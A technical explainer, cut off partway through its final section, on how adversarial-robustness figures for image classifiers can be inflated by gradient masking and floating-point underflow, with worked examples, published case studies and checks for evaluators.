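# When adversarial robustness in vision models is an artefact of numerical error or gradient masking, and how to detect it

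## What does robust accuracy measure, and why can it be too high?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) show two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels one of them a yield sign. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against such inputs, and they usually report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. Many of these figures turned out to be far too high because the attack had missed adversarial examples that existed, often because the gradient it followed was zero, wrong or too noisy to use.

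Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled commercial vision-language models with attack techniques about a decade old. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, they call visual robustness "still largely unsolved".

### How an attack looks for adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any one of these numbers, which makes it a limit on the L-infinity norm of the change. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, it is often 0.3. The budget is meant to be small enough that the changed image still shows the same thing, so a different answer is a mistake.

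In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker either sees only the model's outputs or creates adversarial examples on another model and hopes they also fool the target (a transfer attack). Claims of robustness normally concern white-box attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not vice versa.

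The network computes one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and its answer is the class with the largest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the correct class $y$ receives:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \ell(x,y) = -\log p_y .$$

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, uses only the direction and takes one step of the full size:

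$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\big).$$

If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other change within the budget could do better. Real networks bend, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each one. In the form that Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give:

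$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x^k} \ell(x^k,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, and Π clips every pixel to the budget and to the range from 0 to 1. PGD usually starts at a random point inside the budget. If it instead starts at the original image and takes a single step of size ε, it is the same as FGSM, apart from the clipping to valid pixel values. Some versions use the gradient itself instead of its sign.

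### Why a measured figure is only an upper bound

Write $B(x,\varepsilon)$ for the set of all valid images within the budget around $x$, and $h(x)$ for the model's answer. The true robust accuracy on $n$ test images counts an image only if the model gets every member of that set right:

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in B(x_i,\varepsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{h(x') = y_i\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if false. Computing the minimum exactly is usually infeasible for a network of realistic size, and sampling is a poor substitute because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

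So evaluators run an attack. An attack $a$ picks one image $a(x_i)$ from each set, and the figure that a paper prints is

$$\hat{A}_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{h(a(x_i)) = y_i\} \;\ge\; A(\varepsilon).$$

The inequality holds term by term for any attack or collection of attacks, because a minimum over a set is never larger than the value at one member of it. Running more attacks, and counting an image as lost if any of them succeeds, can only lower the measured accuracy towards the true value. A lower bound on the true robust accuracy requires a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer, which is known as certified robustness.

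A high robust accuracy therefore has two possible explanations: the model has few adversarial examples, or it has many and the attack did not find them. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Both cases can produce the same robust accuracy, so ranking defences by it can put them in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Uesato and colleagues list a defence called PixelDefend at 75% in its original evaluation, against 47% for adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples. Their own attacks reduced PixelDefend to below 10%, while for adversarial training they could say only that the true figure was below 47%. At least 65 points of PixelDefend's original figure were spurious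 robustness, the part that disappears under a better attack within the same budget.

Only an attack within the same budget can show that a robust accuracy is spurious. When Xia and colleagues also allowed attacks limited by the total absolute change across all pixels (the L1 norm), an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell from 56.5% to 3.5%. This is a serious limitation and may matter more in practice than anything else in this area, but it does not make the 56.5% spurious. Carlini and colleagues insist on the same rule for attack papers: an adversarial example outside a defence's stated limits does not break the defence.

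### Why attacks fail on models that are not robust

One reason robust accuracy can be too high is that the attack relies on a misleading gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD stays where it started. Adversarial examples still exist, but reaching them takes a change large enough to alter the rounded values. Even without a defence, rounding in the computer's arithmetic can have a similar effect by replacing a very small gradient with zero. And if the model draws random numbers each time it runs, the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next.

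An attack can also fail because it searches too little, even when its gradient is good. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) cite two published evaluations that used 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 usually need up to 100 or even 1,000 steps. Steps that are too small have the same effect as too few steps, and a search can get stuck where the loss is flat. Some failures are bugs. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last image on its path, even when that image didn't fool the model and an earlier one had.

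The remaining reason is easier to overlook. The attacker needs a wrong answer, and a wrong answer is all or nothing, with no slope to climb, so attacks maximise a smooth stand-in such as cross-entropy. The two can come apart. Xia and colleagues show this with a toy network that has two inputs, $u$ and $v$, and three classes:

$$z_0 = 0.2u + 0.8v, \qquad z_1 = 0.9u + 0.4v, \qquad z_2 = 0.3u + 0.9v.$$

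Take their weights and the input (−0.5, 0), with class 0 as the correct answer and a budget of 0.3. The network gets this input right. Some arithmetic gives the two corners of the budget that matter:

| Corner | Cross-entropy loss | Logits for classes 0, 1, 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, −0.3) | 1.075 | −0.28, −0.30, −0.33 | class 0, correct |
| (−0.2, 0.3) | 1.023 | 0.20, −0.06, 0.21 | class 2, wrong |

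The cross-entropy loss is highest at a corner of the perturbation budget where the network still classifies the input correctly. PGD on cross-entropy moves to that corner from every starting point in the budget, even with an exact gradient, and a million steps would not help. Cross-entropy rises whenever the correct class loses probability, even if that probability is split between two rival classes and neither overtakes the correct one. An attack that instead maximises the margin, the largest rival logit minus the correct one, goes from the original input straight to the other corner, where the network misclassifies it.

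The effect also appears in real networks, though it is smaller than one might expect from the toy example. For an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, Xia and colleagues measured 61.9% robust accuracy when attacking with cross-entropy alone and 56.5% after adding 21 other objectives, at an L-infinity budget of 0.024.

Other authors divide the reasons differently. Xia and colleagues combine wrong gradients and weak searches into a single error term, while Pintor and colleagues separate faults in the landscape that the model and loss produce from faults in how the attack is run. Keeping the three reasons separate is useful mainly because their fixes differ. More steps fix a search that is too short, but they don't help with a zero gradient or with the toy network.

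### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Papernot and colleagues gave the definition of gradient masking that later work cites. They use the term for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. Its output is constant except where the label changes, so an attacker has no slope to follow. The attacker can still build a smoothed version of the classifier, find adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original.

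Papernot and colleagues also showed that training can put a neural network in this state. They trained one on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it at 0.3. Adversarial examples made on the network itself succeeded 10.12% of the time. Examples made on a substitute, which they trained using only the labels the first network returned, succeeded 38.54% of the time. The attack that used less information succeeded nearly four times as often, which makes no sense unless the network's own gradients were misleading. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 instead, the substitute's examples succeeded only 1.31% of the time. They concluded that the smaller training budget had merely flattened the loss close to the training images and that the larger one had stopped the black-box attack, although a failed transfer attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

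Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced the narrower term obfuscated gradients, for masking that follows necessarily from the way someone designed the defence. They distinguish three types:

- shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect because of a non-differentiable step or numerical instability;
- stochastic gradients, which vary because the defence is random;
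- vanishing or exploding gradients, which typically arise when the defence feeds an image through a network many times over.

Obfuscated gradients differ from gradient masking in general in their cause. A rounding step obfuscates gradients whatever the weights are. The network that Papernot and colleagues trained at 0.15 had an ordinary architecture, and its masking came from the training data, so this was gradient masking but not obfuscation. Neither term implies intent. Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues reviewed relied on obfuscated gradients, and some designers had broken the gradient by accident.

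*Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, still lists gradient masking as a recurring pitfall and finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, random and multimodal systems at once.

### Two budgets at which the answer is known in advance

Nobody knows the true robust accuracy of a typical network at a perturbation budget of 8/255. At two much larger budgets, a short argument is enough to determine it for any classifier, without access to the weights.

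At ε = 0.5, an attacker can set every pixel of any image to 0.5. Each pixel started between 0 and 1, so none moves by more than 0.5, and the same grey image is within the budget of every test image. A classifier that gives this image a single label is right only for the test images with that label, which make up $1/K$ of a balanced test set with $K$ classes. Replacing every image with the grey one is an attack, so the upper-bound argument gives $A(0.5) \le 1/K$, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Guessing at random does not help, because the classifier's expected accuracy on the grey image is still $1/K$ whatever probabilities it assigns to the classes.

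At ε = 1 the budget allows any image, because two pixel values between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1. The attacker may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. For each test image, the budget therefore includes some image that the classifier gives a label other than the test image's correct one, so robust accuracy is zero. The exception is a useless classifier that gives every image the same label, which keeps its accuracy of $1/K$ at every budget.

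The formula for $A(\varepsilon)$ keeps the original label even when the perturbed image is a grey square, which has no correct label, or a truck still labelled as a cat. This would matter if the aim were to criticise the model, but the aim is to check the attack. If a paper plots accuracy against budget and the curve lies above chance at 0.5 or above zero at 1, the attack has missed adversarial examples that certainly exist.

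A recent example is SABRE, a defence that filters images before classifying them, which appeared at a leading computer security conference in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that a figure in the SABRE paper shows an accuracy of about 92.66% at ε = 0.5. SABRE's developers replied that the theoretical limit was sound but did not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations. But an attacker doesn't need to search for them, because at this ε any image can be turned grey. Carlini then changed one line of the evaluation code, and with 100 attack steps the accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 0%. The accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was also 0%.

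Only that second step showed that SABRE was fragile. The impossible curve showed only that the attack had failed, and the same is true of a masked gradient. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking does not shrink the set of adversarial examples, but it does not enlarge the set either. If a model with masked gradients has a reported robust accuracy of 90%, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. Narrowing that range takes a working attack or a proof.

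## How does floating-point arithmetic make an attack fail?

The simplest way floating-point arithmetic makes an attack fail is by rounding its gradient to zero. Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of binary digits and a limited range of exponents, and an attack on a very confident classifier produces values that cannot be represented within these limits.

### How confidence shrinks the gradient

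Differentiating the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit $z_i$ gives the softmax probability minus the label, $p_i - \mathbf{1}\{i=y\}$. The chain rule then gives the gradient that the attack follows:

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_i \big(p_i - \mathbf{1}\{i=y\}\big)\nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

The second form holds because the probabilities add up to 1. Every term in it contains the probability of a wrong class. If the model classifies the input correctly and its logit gap (the largest logit minus the second largest) is Δ, each of these probabilities is at most $e^{-\Delta}$.

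Now multiply all the logits by a constant $c > 0$. Their order stays the same, so the model gives the same answer to every possible image, and its true robust accuracy is the same at every perturbation budget. But the gradient becomes

$$c \sum_{i \ne y} p_i^{(c)} \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y),$$

where $p^{(c)}$ is the softmax of the scaled logits. For large $c$ it shrinks roughly like $c\,e^{-c\Delta}$. One multiplication at the end of a network can therefore make the cross-entropy gradient as small as anyone likes without moving a single adversarial example.

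A linear model with two inputs, $u$ and $v$, and two classes can show this. Its logits are $z_0 = c(u-v)$ and $z_1 = c(v-u)$. It correctly assigns the input (0.6, 0.5) to class 0, with a logit gap of $0.2c$. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can reach (0.5, 0.6), which the model assigns to class 1 whatever the value of $c$. The gradient points in that direction, with components $-2c\,p_1$ for $u$ and $2c\,p_1$ for $v$. The last column below gives the second component as a program would compute it in float32, the usual 32-bit format, by subtracting the label from the softmax output and then multiplying.

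| $c$ | Logit gap | Exact gradient for $v$ | Gradient in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 20 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 600 | 120 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0 |

At $c = 600$ FGSM and PGD leave the image where it is, and the model looks perfectly robust to them.

In the middle row, where the gap is 20, the float32 value of $p_0$ is exactly 1, so $p_0 - 1$ is 0 and the gradient loses the correct class's term. This does no harm here because the rival class's term has the same sign and the attack uses only signs. It can do harm in other cases, such as when brightening a pixel raises the correct logit by 3 and the rival logit by 1. The attacker should darken that pixel, but without the correct class's term the computed gradient has the wrong sign, so the attack brightens it.

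### Where each number format gives out

Two failures occur at different logit gaps, and rounding occurs at the smaller one. Float32 keeps 24 significant binary digits, so adding $2^{-24}$ or less to 1 gives 1. The sum $1 + e^{-\Delta}$ in the softmax therefore rounds to 1 once the gap $\Delta$ reaches $24 \ln 2$, or about 16.6.

Underflow, the replacement of a number too small for the format by zero, comes much later. The smallest float32 number with full precision is $2^{-126}$, and $e^{-\Delta}$ falls below it at a gap of about 87. Beneath that lie the subnormal numbers, which the format stores with fewer and fewer digits, down to $2^{-149}$. A gap of about 103 takes $e^{-\Delta}$ below even that. (Rounding to the nearest number puts off the final zero by another 0.7.) The same arithmetic for other formats gives:

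| Format | $1+e^{-\Delta}$ rounds to 1 | $e^{-\Delta}$ becomes subnormal | $e^{-\Delta}$ is below the smallest subnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 87.3 | 92.2 |
| float16 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| float32 | 16.6 | 87.3 | 103.3 |
| float64 | 36.7 | 708.4 | 744.4 |

Float16 underflows early because it has few exponent bits. Bfloat16 has the exponent range of float32 but only 8 significant bits, so it rounds early and underflows late. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives zero-gradient thresholds for float16, float32 and float64 that agree with the last column.

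### Ballot readers without any defence

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found logit gaps of 100 in ordinary networks. They trained six models, from a linear classifier with about 2,000 parameters to vision transformers with nearly 57 million, to decide whether a voter had filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. None of the models is in use in a real voting machine. The models also had no defence, so in the terms of the previous section this is gradient masking without obfuscation.

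The gaps come from training. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss slightly, so training keeps scaling them up. Telling a filled bubble from an empty one is easy, and most of the models reached at least 99.9% accuracy on such images. For the two networks with the most zero gradients, Mahmood and colleagues also left out weight decay, a penalty on large weights that would have limited the logits.

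Mahmood and colleagues compare two similar-looking marks, both of which one of these networks, a ResNet-20, classifies correctly. The logits are 49.218 and −48.582 for mark A, a gap of 97.8, and 18.516 and −18.059 for mark B, a gap of 36.575. The network's gradient was zero for A and non-zero for B, which they attribute to underflow in A's softmax.

That is nearly right, but the wrong-class probability for A does not always become zero at this step. It is $e^{-97.8}$, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, a subnormal number roughly 240 times the smallest that float32 can hold. Some processors and libraries replace subnormals with zero to save time. Even if the program keeps them, the number will probably become zero during backpropagation to the pixels. Averaging the loss over a batch of 1,000 images rounds it to zero, and so does multiplying it by a weight smaller than about 1/500.

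The gradient at mark B is non-zero but may still be badly wrong. The wrong-class probability there is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which float32 can represent. The correct-class probability should be 1 minus that, and Mahmood and colleagues print it as 0.9999999. If that is the stored value, the correct class's component of the gradient is about −10⁻⁷ instead of −1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the rounding error is several hundred million times larger than the exact value. The error happens to have a useful sign, so the attack would still try to lower the correct logit. If the probability had rounded to exactly 1, that component would have been zero and only the wrong class's component would have remained. The gradient is non-zero in both cases, so a check for zero gradients would not detect the error.

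Mahmood and colleagues also blame TensorFloat-32, a format with 11 significant bits that NVIDIA hardware uses by default for convolutions. It makes the logits less accurate, but it has as many exponent bits as float32, so it does not underflow sooner. They did not test 64-bit arithmetic, in which a gap of 97.8 is far too small to cause underflow.

### How much of the ballot readers' robustness was spurious

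Mahmood and colleagues counted zero gradients by running 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that each model classified correctly. They trained each model on either Gray-B, which contains only clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, or Gray-C, which adds over 400,000 artificial marks close to the borderline between filled and empty.

For the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. For SimpleCNN, a small three-layer network, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the empty ones. SimpleCNN gave the wrong class an average probability of about 10⁻²¹ on empty bubbles, which is well within float32's range. The linear classifier had no zero gradients. When the ResNet-20 was trained on Gray-C, the gradient was zero for only 179 of 1,000 images.

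Then they attacked every model twice with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One run used cross-entropy and the other used the difference between the two logits, which involves no exponentials. Robust accuracy, in per cent, for four of the twelve models:

| Model and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
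| | logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | logit difference | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-B | cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 |
| | logit difference | 100 | 100 | 58.4 | 0 |
| CaiT (a transformer), Gray-B | cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 50.1 | 0 |
| | logit difference | 100 | 100 | 50.1 | 0 |

For the two ResNet-20 models, the number of zero gradients was a poor guide to how much robustness would disappear under the better attack. Gray-C had 179 zero gradients, and all of its 64.7% robustness at 16/255 was spurious. All 1,000 of Gray-B's gradients were zero, but that attack removed only half a percentage point at the same budget. Gray-B's figures collapsed only at much larger budgets, and the collapse at 255/255 was inevitable because that budget allows any image.

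It isn't surprising that when a network is trained only on clear cases, changing each pixel by 6% of the brightness range rarely changes its classification. But this training also makes it handle borderline marks badly. On validation images that included borderline marks, the Gray-B network scored 78.6% and the Gray-C network 90.9%.

With cross-entropy loss, the robust accuracy measured by APGD also rose with the budget, from 16.8% to 64.7% for the ResNet-20 on Gray-C, which is impossible for true robust accuracy. A likely reason is that APGD takes larger first steps when the budget is larger, and these steps land where the gradient has underflowed. Under plain PGD, the same network's measured accuracy stayed at 16.6% for every budget from 4/255 to 255/255. That is close to the 17.9% of images whose gradient was zero at the start, which PGD cannot change.

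However, FGSM with cross-entropy brought the Gray-B ResNet-20 down to 99.5% at 16/255 and 0% at 255/255, almost exactly as the logit difference did. If all the gradients were zero, FGSM should have changed nothing. Mahmood and colleagues mention this exception but do not explain it. Perhaps the two experiments computed the loss differently.

All these figures are for digital images. When Mahmood and colleagues printed the altered empty bubbles and scanned them again, the Gray-C ResNet-20 classified 96.2% of them correctly at 16/255, compared with 0% before printing.

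### Defences that worked by saturating something

Ten years earlier, researchers had mistaken the same effect for a defence. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation. The defender trains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier network, and during training divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before the softmax. Removing this division after training multiplies the logits that reach the softmax by the temperature, which is the multiplication by $c$ described at the start of this section.

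"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network and reduced the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. It attributed the robustness to the smaller gradients. The gradient scales roughly with $e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the logit gap, so a reduction by a factor of 10³⁰ corresponds to an increase of about 69 in the gap.

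In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) restored the division, which made the softmax inputs smaller. With this and two other minor changes, a standard attack made distilled MNIST networks give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they presented three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

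An even simpler attack may have been enough. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a targeted version of FGSM also gets past distillation, and the algebra shows why it should. Suppose the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and lowers $-\log p_t$ instead of raising $-\log p_y$. The gradient of this new loss is

$$\sum_i p_i \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_t \;\approx\; \nabla_x (z_y - z_t) \quad \text{when } p_y \approx 1.$$

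An attacker can increase $\log p_t$, the log-probability of a chosen wrong class $t$. The gradient of this quantity is not multiplied by a small probability, so it keeps its full size however confident the model is. In a two-class problem such as ballot reading, there is only one wrong class to target, so the attacker only has to swap the label. The attacker must use the logarithm because the gradient of $p_t$ is proportional to $p_t$ and vanishes with it.

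Saturation can also happen deeper in the network, where changing the loss will not help. A 2017 paper proposed a biologically inspired defence that pushes a network's internal activations to the flat ends of the activation function. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained such networks. One used the sigmoid $s(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, whose slope is $s(1-s)$. In float32 that slope is exactly zero once $a$ exceeds about 16.6, because $s$ rounds to 1. The saturated network scored 97.2% on clean images and 96.6% under FGSM. More than 98% of its gradient elements were exactly zero, and for 97.9% of the images the entire gradient was zero.

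Brendel and Bethge lowered the gain of the sigmoids (the factor that multiplies $a$) while computing the gradient, then tested the resulting images on the original network. A moderately lower gain hardly changes activations that are already close to 0 or 1, but it brings the slope back into range. FGSM then reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 1.7%. In a second network, which used ReLU activations (ReLU replaces negative values with zero), the softmax had saturated instead, and scaling down the last layer's activations let the attack reduce accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original paper's code, so they broke their own reproduction of it.

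In a later defence, the problem was hidden in the code. The defence trains many classifiers that each answer 0 or 1, then compares their combined answers with a code word for each class, much as error-correcting codes repair a garbled message. Its developers reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They also reported nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which made Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues suspicious (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The developers had taken the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking.

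The code passed each classifier's output through a sigmoid, took a logarithm while combining the outputs, fed the result to a softmax, and took another logarithm for the loss. Each stage can lose information needed by the next. If the sigmoid rounds to 1, its gradient is zero, and if it underflows to 0, its logarithm is minus infinity. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a logit difference, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each wrong class in turn, restarted the attack five times, and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way, which brought accuracy below 5%. So fixing the unstable arithmetic and changing the loss together removed at least 37 of the 57 points of accuracy, and searching more thoroughly removed most of the rest.

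Large logit gaps do not always fully explain why an attack fails. Another defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined had its largest logit near 0 and all the others near −200, a gap far too large for softmax in float32. Dividing the logits by a constant, as for distillation, lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. Its accuracy fell below 0.5% when they dropped softmax and attacked the distances from which the defence computes its logits.

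### Losses without exponentials

The logit difference that keeps turning up in these attacks comes from Carlini and Wagner's second paper. In its untargeted form, often called the margin loss or C&W loss, it is the margin that defeated the toy network in the previous section:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y .$$

The margin loss contains no exponential, so it does not underflow, and its gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. However, at each step the attack targets only the class that is currently closest to overtaking the true one. It ignores the remaining logits, even if another class would be easier to reach in the end.

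Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR) in 2020. It divides the margin by the distance between the largest and the third-largest logit:

$$\ell_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} ,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. Multiplying all logits by a constant, or adding one to all of them, leaves this loss unchanged. It uses at most four logits and needs at least three classes. Mahmood and colleagues had only two, so they dropped the denominator, and what they call a modified DLR loss is in effect the margin loss.

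### Rescaling the logits

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and changed its input. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), divides the logits by the current logit gap before the softmax:

$$\ell_{\text{MIFPE}}(z,y) = \ell_{\text{CE}}\!\left(\frac{T}{\Delta}\, z,\; y\right), \qquad T = 1 .$$

The program recomputes Δ at every step, so the gap that reaches the softmax is always 1. It treats Δ as a constant when it differentiates. For mark A of the ballot study, the wrong-class probability rises from 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ to 0.27. All the logits still contribute to the loss, which Yu and Xu consider the main advantage over the margin and DLR losses.

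They chose $T = 1$ by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tried to derive the best value. For an image that the model still classifies correctly, they bound the relative error of the most important part of the gradient by

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{\big|\,c\,(1 - p^{(c)}_{(1)})\,\nabla_x (z_{(2)} - z_{(1)})\big|}, \qquad c = \frac{t}{\Delta},$$

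where $p^{(c)}_{(1)}$ is the largest probability after scaling and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is $2^{-10}$, $2^{-23}$ or $2^{-52}$ for 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers. The error is smallest where $c(1-p^{(c)}_{(1)})$ is largest. Their loss, T-MIFPE, uses that value of $t$ and recomputes it at each step. Once the image is misclassified it switches to a different rule, which chooses a scale that keeps the correct class's probability from underflowing.

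With two classes, the quantity to maximise is proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$, which peaks where $t = 1 + e^{-t}$, at about $t = 1.28$. At $t = 1$ it is within 4% of its peak, so T-MIFPE can improve only slightly on MIFPE.

The derivation has two weak points. It assumes that rounding error has a fixed absolute size, which is reasonable when subtracting a probability near 1 from 1, but not for the small exponentials, which floating-point formats store with a fixed relative accuracy until they become subnormal. It also treats sums in the formula for the best $t$ as constants, although they depend on $t$.

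Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss and compared the results with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that needs at least 4,900 steps. Four of the CIFAR-10 models they tested, at a budget of 8/255, show the range of results. One uses neural level sets, a defence that controls the position of the decision boundary during training. Another uses TRADES and a third uses MMA training, both variants of adversarial training. The fourth, the "large network", is also adversarially trained and has some of the highest robust accuracy in the comparison.

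| Robust accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| Large network | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.95 | 65.87 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |

Neural level sets is a clear case of underflow. Yu and Xu found that its logit gaps run into the thousands. Any loss that avoids the large exponents removes at least 34 points of spurious robustness, and the plain margin loss removes slightly more than either rescaled loss.

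On the other models, the differences are a few points at most. MIFPE beats cross-entropy by about 2 points on TRADES and on the large network, and T-MIFPE improves on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points on any CIFAR-10 model at this budget. DLR did worse than the plain margin on every model Yu and colleagues tested. They tried only untargeted attacks, so the comparison leaves out the label-swapping trick, which requires no extra computation.

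It is doubtful that floating-point error explains even those 2 points. The TRADES model's logit gaps stay below about 10, so nothing underflows in float32. Yu and Xu argue that rounding error is the cause, but when they ran the attack in float16, float32 and float64, ordinary PGD found almost the same robust accuracy each time. They conclude that higher precision doesn't help. The more natural reading is that rounding wasn't the cause, because going from 16 to 64 bits shrinks rounding errors by a factor of about four trillion.

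Rescaling would matter even in exact arithmetic, because with more than two classes it also changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class. A very small $T$ makes the attack push towards all wrong classes about equally, a very large one makes it push towards only the nearest, and $T = 1$ lies in between. Xia and colleagues' toy network had already shown that an attack with perfect gradients can fail if its direction is a bad compromise between the wrong classes. On this account, MIFPE is a good loss for most models because it gives the attack a better direction, and for the few with enormous logits it also prevents underflow.

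An attack can still overestimate robustness after correcting for floating-point error. For the MMA-trained model, T-MIFPE, which rescales the logits, gives a robust accuracy of 47.05%, while AutoAttack lowers it to 39.76%. The T-MIFPE figure is therefore at least 7 points too high, for reasons that rescaling the logits does not fix.

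## Which numerical checks show whether a gradient can be trusted?

A gradient of exactly zero is easy to notice, but rounding can also leave a gradient that is non-zero and badly wrong, as it did for one of the ballot marks. Evaluators who suspect such a fault usually try to build a stronger attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls this time-consuming and often non-obvious, and instead proposes measuring how strongly a network masks its gradients. Four simpler checks need only the attack the evaluator already has. Each misses some faults, so all four are worth running.

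### Zeros, precision and scale

The easiest check is to count the zeros in the gradient. At every step of the attack, for each image that the model still classifies correctly, the evaluator records how many entries of the gradient are exactly zero, how many are subnormal (below about 10⁻³⁸ in float32) and how many are not valid numbers. If every entry is zero, the gradient gives the attack no direction in which to change the image, so the model's correct answer is not evidence of robustness. Scattered zeros are normal, because some pixels, such as those at the edge of a handwritten digit, may not affect the model's output. Every step needs checking because an attack can start with a good gradient and later reach a region where the gradient is zero.

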